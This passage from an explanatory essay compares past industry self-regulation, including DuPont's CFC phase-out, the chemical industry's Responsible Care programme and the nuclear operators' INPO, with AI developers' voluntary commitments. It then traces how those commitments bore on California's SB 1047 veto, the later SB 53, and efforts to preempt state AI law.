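Lyon was more worried about voluntary programmes that governments create. He wrote that industries tend to regulate themselves when they fear a law, while American officials tend to offer voluntary programmes when they can't get one passed. President Bill Clinton's administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, gave up by June after strong opposition, and later that year announced a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) had already modelled such agreements as weak tools for officials whose first choice was politically impossible.

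These programmes can also make the law harder to pass. A company that expects a lenient voluntary programme if a bill fails has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate itself in the meantime.

The 2023 commitments have features of both types. The White House was promising legislation, so the companies had some reason to fear a law, but the White House didn't have the votes in Congress to pass one. The Accord looks more like Clinton's climate plan, except that Trump didn't try to pass a law first.

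A voluntary step can also lead to stricter law, if the company taking it would profit from the stricter law. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Its patents had expired and its margins were low. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. In June 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000.

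Lyon explains that DuPont had shown regulators that alternatives were affordable, which convinced them more than lobbying could have. DuPont also led the market in those alternatives, so it gained most from the stricter rule. The public probably gained too, because the ozone layer mattered more than competition in refrigerants. An AI company that already pays for outside audits is in a similar position when it asks Congress to make them mandatory. Its motive may be commercial, but it has shown that a company can undergo these audits and stay in business.

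### Chemical companies without penalties

The best-known study of industry self-regulation found that it didn't work very well in the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. People mostly didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company's reputation depended on the worst of them. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

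King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes Responsible Care as a programme of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for the results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but no code specified by how much, and a programme to use less office paper could have counted. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

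King and Lenox could check the results because a federal law made manufacturers report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and its part of the industry.

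Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster. Their models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members might have looked dirtier at first because they reported more honestly.

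The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped mostly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Members' falling emissions alone would have made the programme look successful.

They blame the lack of penalties. Poor performers could join to improve their image, and nobody outside the association checked whether they did the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that when a failure harms the whole industry, each company is tempted to let the others do the work.

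By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on the research, cites a federal report that directly credited the study with helping to improve the programme. But outsiders found the problem only because the law already required companies to publish comparable data.

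No such data exist for AI developers, so Wang and colleagues could not test the 2023 commitments in the same way. Like the chemical codes, the commitments set few targets. The AI industry does have one advantage over the chemical industry. Customers can tell Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI apart, so a careful company can keep more of the benefit of its own reputation.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

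American nuclear operators had a much stronger system. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees described it in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO sent teams, many of which included staff borrowed from other operators, to inspect and rate each plant. Chief executives heard the ratings together, so they all knew whose plants were badly managed.

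The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business. They also shared some of the financial risk, because the federal Price-Anderson Act can require the operators of all large reactors to contribute if an accident at one of them causes more damage than its own insurance covers.

Peer pressure was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed every plant and could close it. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Operators had to take a colleague's criticism seriously because the colleague might tell the regulator.

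Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed history of one industry, with no similar operators outside INPO for comparison. The NRC was also changing its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. Still, the contrast with Responsible Care is large, and several things could explain it.

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI developers in December 2026 |
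|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for breaking a promise | Expulsion, which the association never used | A bad report to a regulator that could close the plant | None in the commitments; small state fines for breaking a published framework; unpredictable federal pressure |
| Outside inspection | Not required | By INPO and the NRC | CAISI tests some models by agreement; the Accord's auditors have yet to report |
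| Shared cost of an accident | Reputation | Reputation and money | Mostly reputation |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by government regulation | Very strong |

AI developers most resemble the nuclear operators in number, since only a handful build frontier models. They also seem to believe that one company's disaster would hurt them all. But an AI company that delays a model might lose customers to a rival, which did not usually happen to a nuclear operator that shut a reactor for repairs. The Frontier Model Forum lets companies share information about dangers, but it doesn't send inspectors into its members' offices. The Accord would be more like INPO if an auditor could report a serious fault to an agency with the power to stop the model.

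### Which companies follow through

Factors other than penalties also matter. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and asked which of those that had formally committed to police themselves then complied better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of penalties. These findings are compatible, because expecting regular inspections gives managers a reason to make a programme work, while managers who announce one to get out of trouble may lose interest when the trouble passes.

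Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Facilities that chose to commit may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. All of them also already had to obey a detailed federal statute, whereas AI companies mostly don't face one.

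If the same pattern holds for AI, Anthropic's promises of June 2026 are a mild concern, because Anthropic made them to get its models back on the market. Companies made the 2023 commitments more freely, but nobody monitored the companies closely enough to make those commitments effective. Regular inspection of every frontier developer would help more than an occasional drastic sanction against one. The finding about poor compliers suggests that voluntary promises will have the least effect at the companies that most need to change.

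### Whether people stop asking for law

The three studies above measured how companies behaved. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the other half of the theory, that a voluntary programme reduces demand for a law. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The bird conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

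Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, even among activists and officials, who might be expected to see through them. Malhotra explained in Stanford GSB (2019) that a company can use such a programme to signal that it is solving the problem and that burdensome rules are unnecessary.

Because these were experiments, they are better evidence of cause and effect than the order of events. But people in an experiment hear about a programme and then answer questions, without spending three years reading about companies that rewrote their promises or hearing from lobbyists on both sides.

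The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This is slightly uncomfortable, because a programme that covers everyone is also better at preventing harm. The 2023 commitments were not universal, since xAI stayed out. The Accord comes closer to universal membership among the leading American developers, so it may reduce support for law more, even though it covers fewer subjects.

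Voluntary commitments have not ended public demand for AI regulation. Almost three years after the first commitments, the Future of Life Institute's poll of Republican voters found support for government testing. The poll can't show whether the commitments reduced that support or increased it by teaching voters that testing was possible.

### From company promises to statutes

The first evidence that AI commitments prepared the way for law is Biden's executive order, which followed the first commitments and covered two of the same subjects, red-teaming and the protection of model weights. But the White House was already working on the order when the first companies signed. The commitments may have helped officials learn what companies could do, or the same team may have produced both in response to public alarm about ChatGPT. If Bruce Reed's office had skipped the commitments, Biden might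 have signed much the same order, perhaps sooner.

The influence of company frameworks on state law is easier to trace. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. SB 53 and the RAISE Act later required large developers to have such safety frameworks. Legislators copied a specific tool that companies had developed, which is much stronger evidence of influence than the order of events alone.

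Even so, copying company frameworks may not have made a law more likely. Without them, legislators might have borrowed from aviation or medical rules and written something stricter. The frameworks could have brought regulation forward but also weakened it.

### The fight over SB 1047

California nearly passed a stronger law first, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In its final form, the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as Biden's order. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

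Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in a letter to the legislature in July. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after their carelessness had caused a catastrophe, and it opposed creating a new state agency to oversee them. The legislature accepted many of its suggestions. On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he wasn't certain.

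OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would only require large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already committed to doing.

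Meta worried that developers who published their model weights would be liable for what other people did with them. The AI Alliance, a group IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, also opposed the bill. Its opposition fits IBM's long-standing preference for regulating how people use AI.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, at almost the same time as OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute. Sam Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. He was in effect offering a voluntary federal programme as a better alternative to the binding state bill, which was then on its way to the governor.

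Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also pointed to the AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, but accepted that California might have to act if Congress did not.

The voluntary system played some part in the argument for delay, but it is much harder to say that it caused the veto. Investors, startups, academics and several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, many of them because they feared it would harm open models or small companies. Newsom might have vetoed it even if no company had made voluntary commitments. Wiener also used those commitments to argue for the bill, since it is hard for a company to object that a requirement is too burdensome when it has already promised to meet it.

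Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. A group of experts he had convened had recommended more transparency. The new law left out the vetoed bill's duty to take reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits. California therefore got a weaker frontier AI law, about a year later than it might have. The law can be cited as evidence that voluntary commitments prepare regulation or, because of what it omits, that they delay it.

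### Asking for a federal law that doesn't exist

Kwon argued for federal rules, but Congress has passed none in the more than two years since, which weakens the argument. A company that opposes a state bill on the grounds that Congress should act, but then does little to help Congress act, gets the same result as one that opposes all regulation.

Overriding state laws before a federal statute exists would make this worse. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to block most state AI laws for ten years without putting a federal safety law in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an order pursuing the same aim through lawsuits and funding conditions. In the theory, such measures raise *K*, the cost of getting a law, because campaigners who fail in Congress can no longer turn to state legislatures such as California's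 or New York's. Companies could then prevent regulation with a smaller *V*.

A company may want to override state law without wanting to delay regulation, because it could reasonably prefer one strong federal law to fifty different ones. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would override some state laws while creating federal duties. The public keeps some protection throughout if Congress passes the federal duties first or in the same bill. But if Congress overrides the states first, companies have less reason to support the federal duties afterwards.

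The new Congress will provide a cleaner test than SB 1047 did, because the Accord's signers have promised to hire auditors before it meets in January 2027. Some signers may argue that legislators should wait for the audit results. That would be a fair request if the company making it offered a date for the results and agreed to publish them. Without a date, the request would be very hard to distinguish from asking Congress not to legislate at all.
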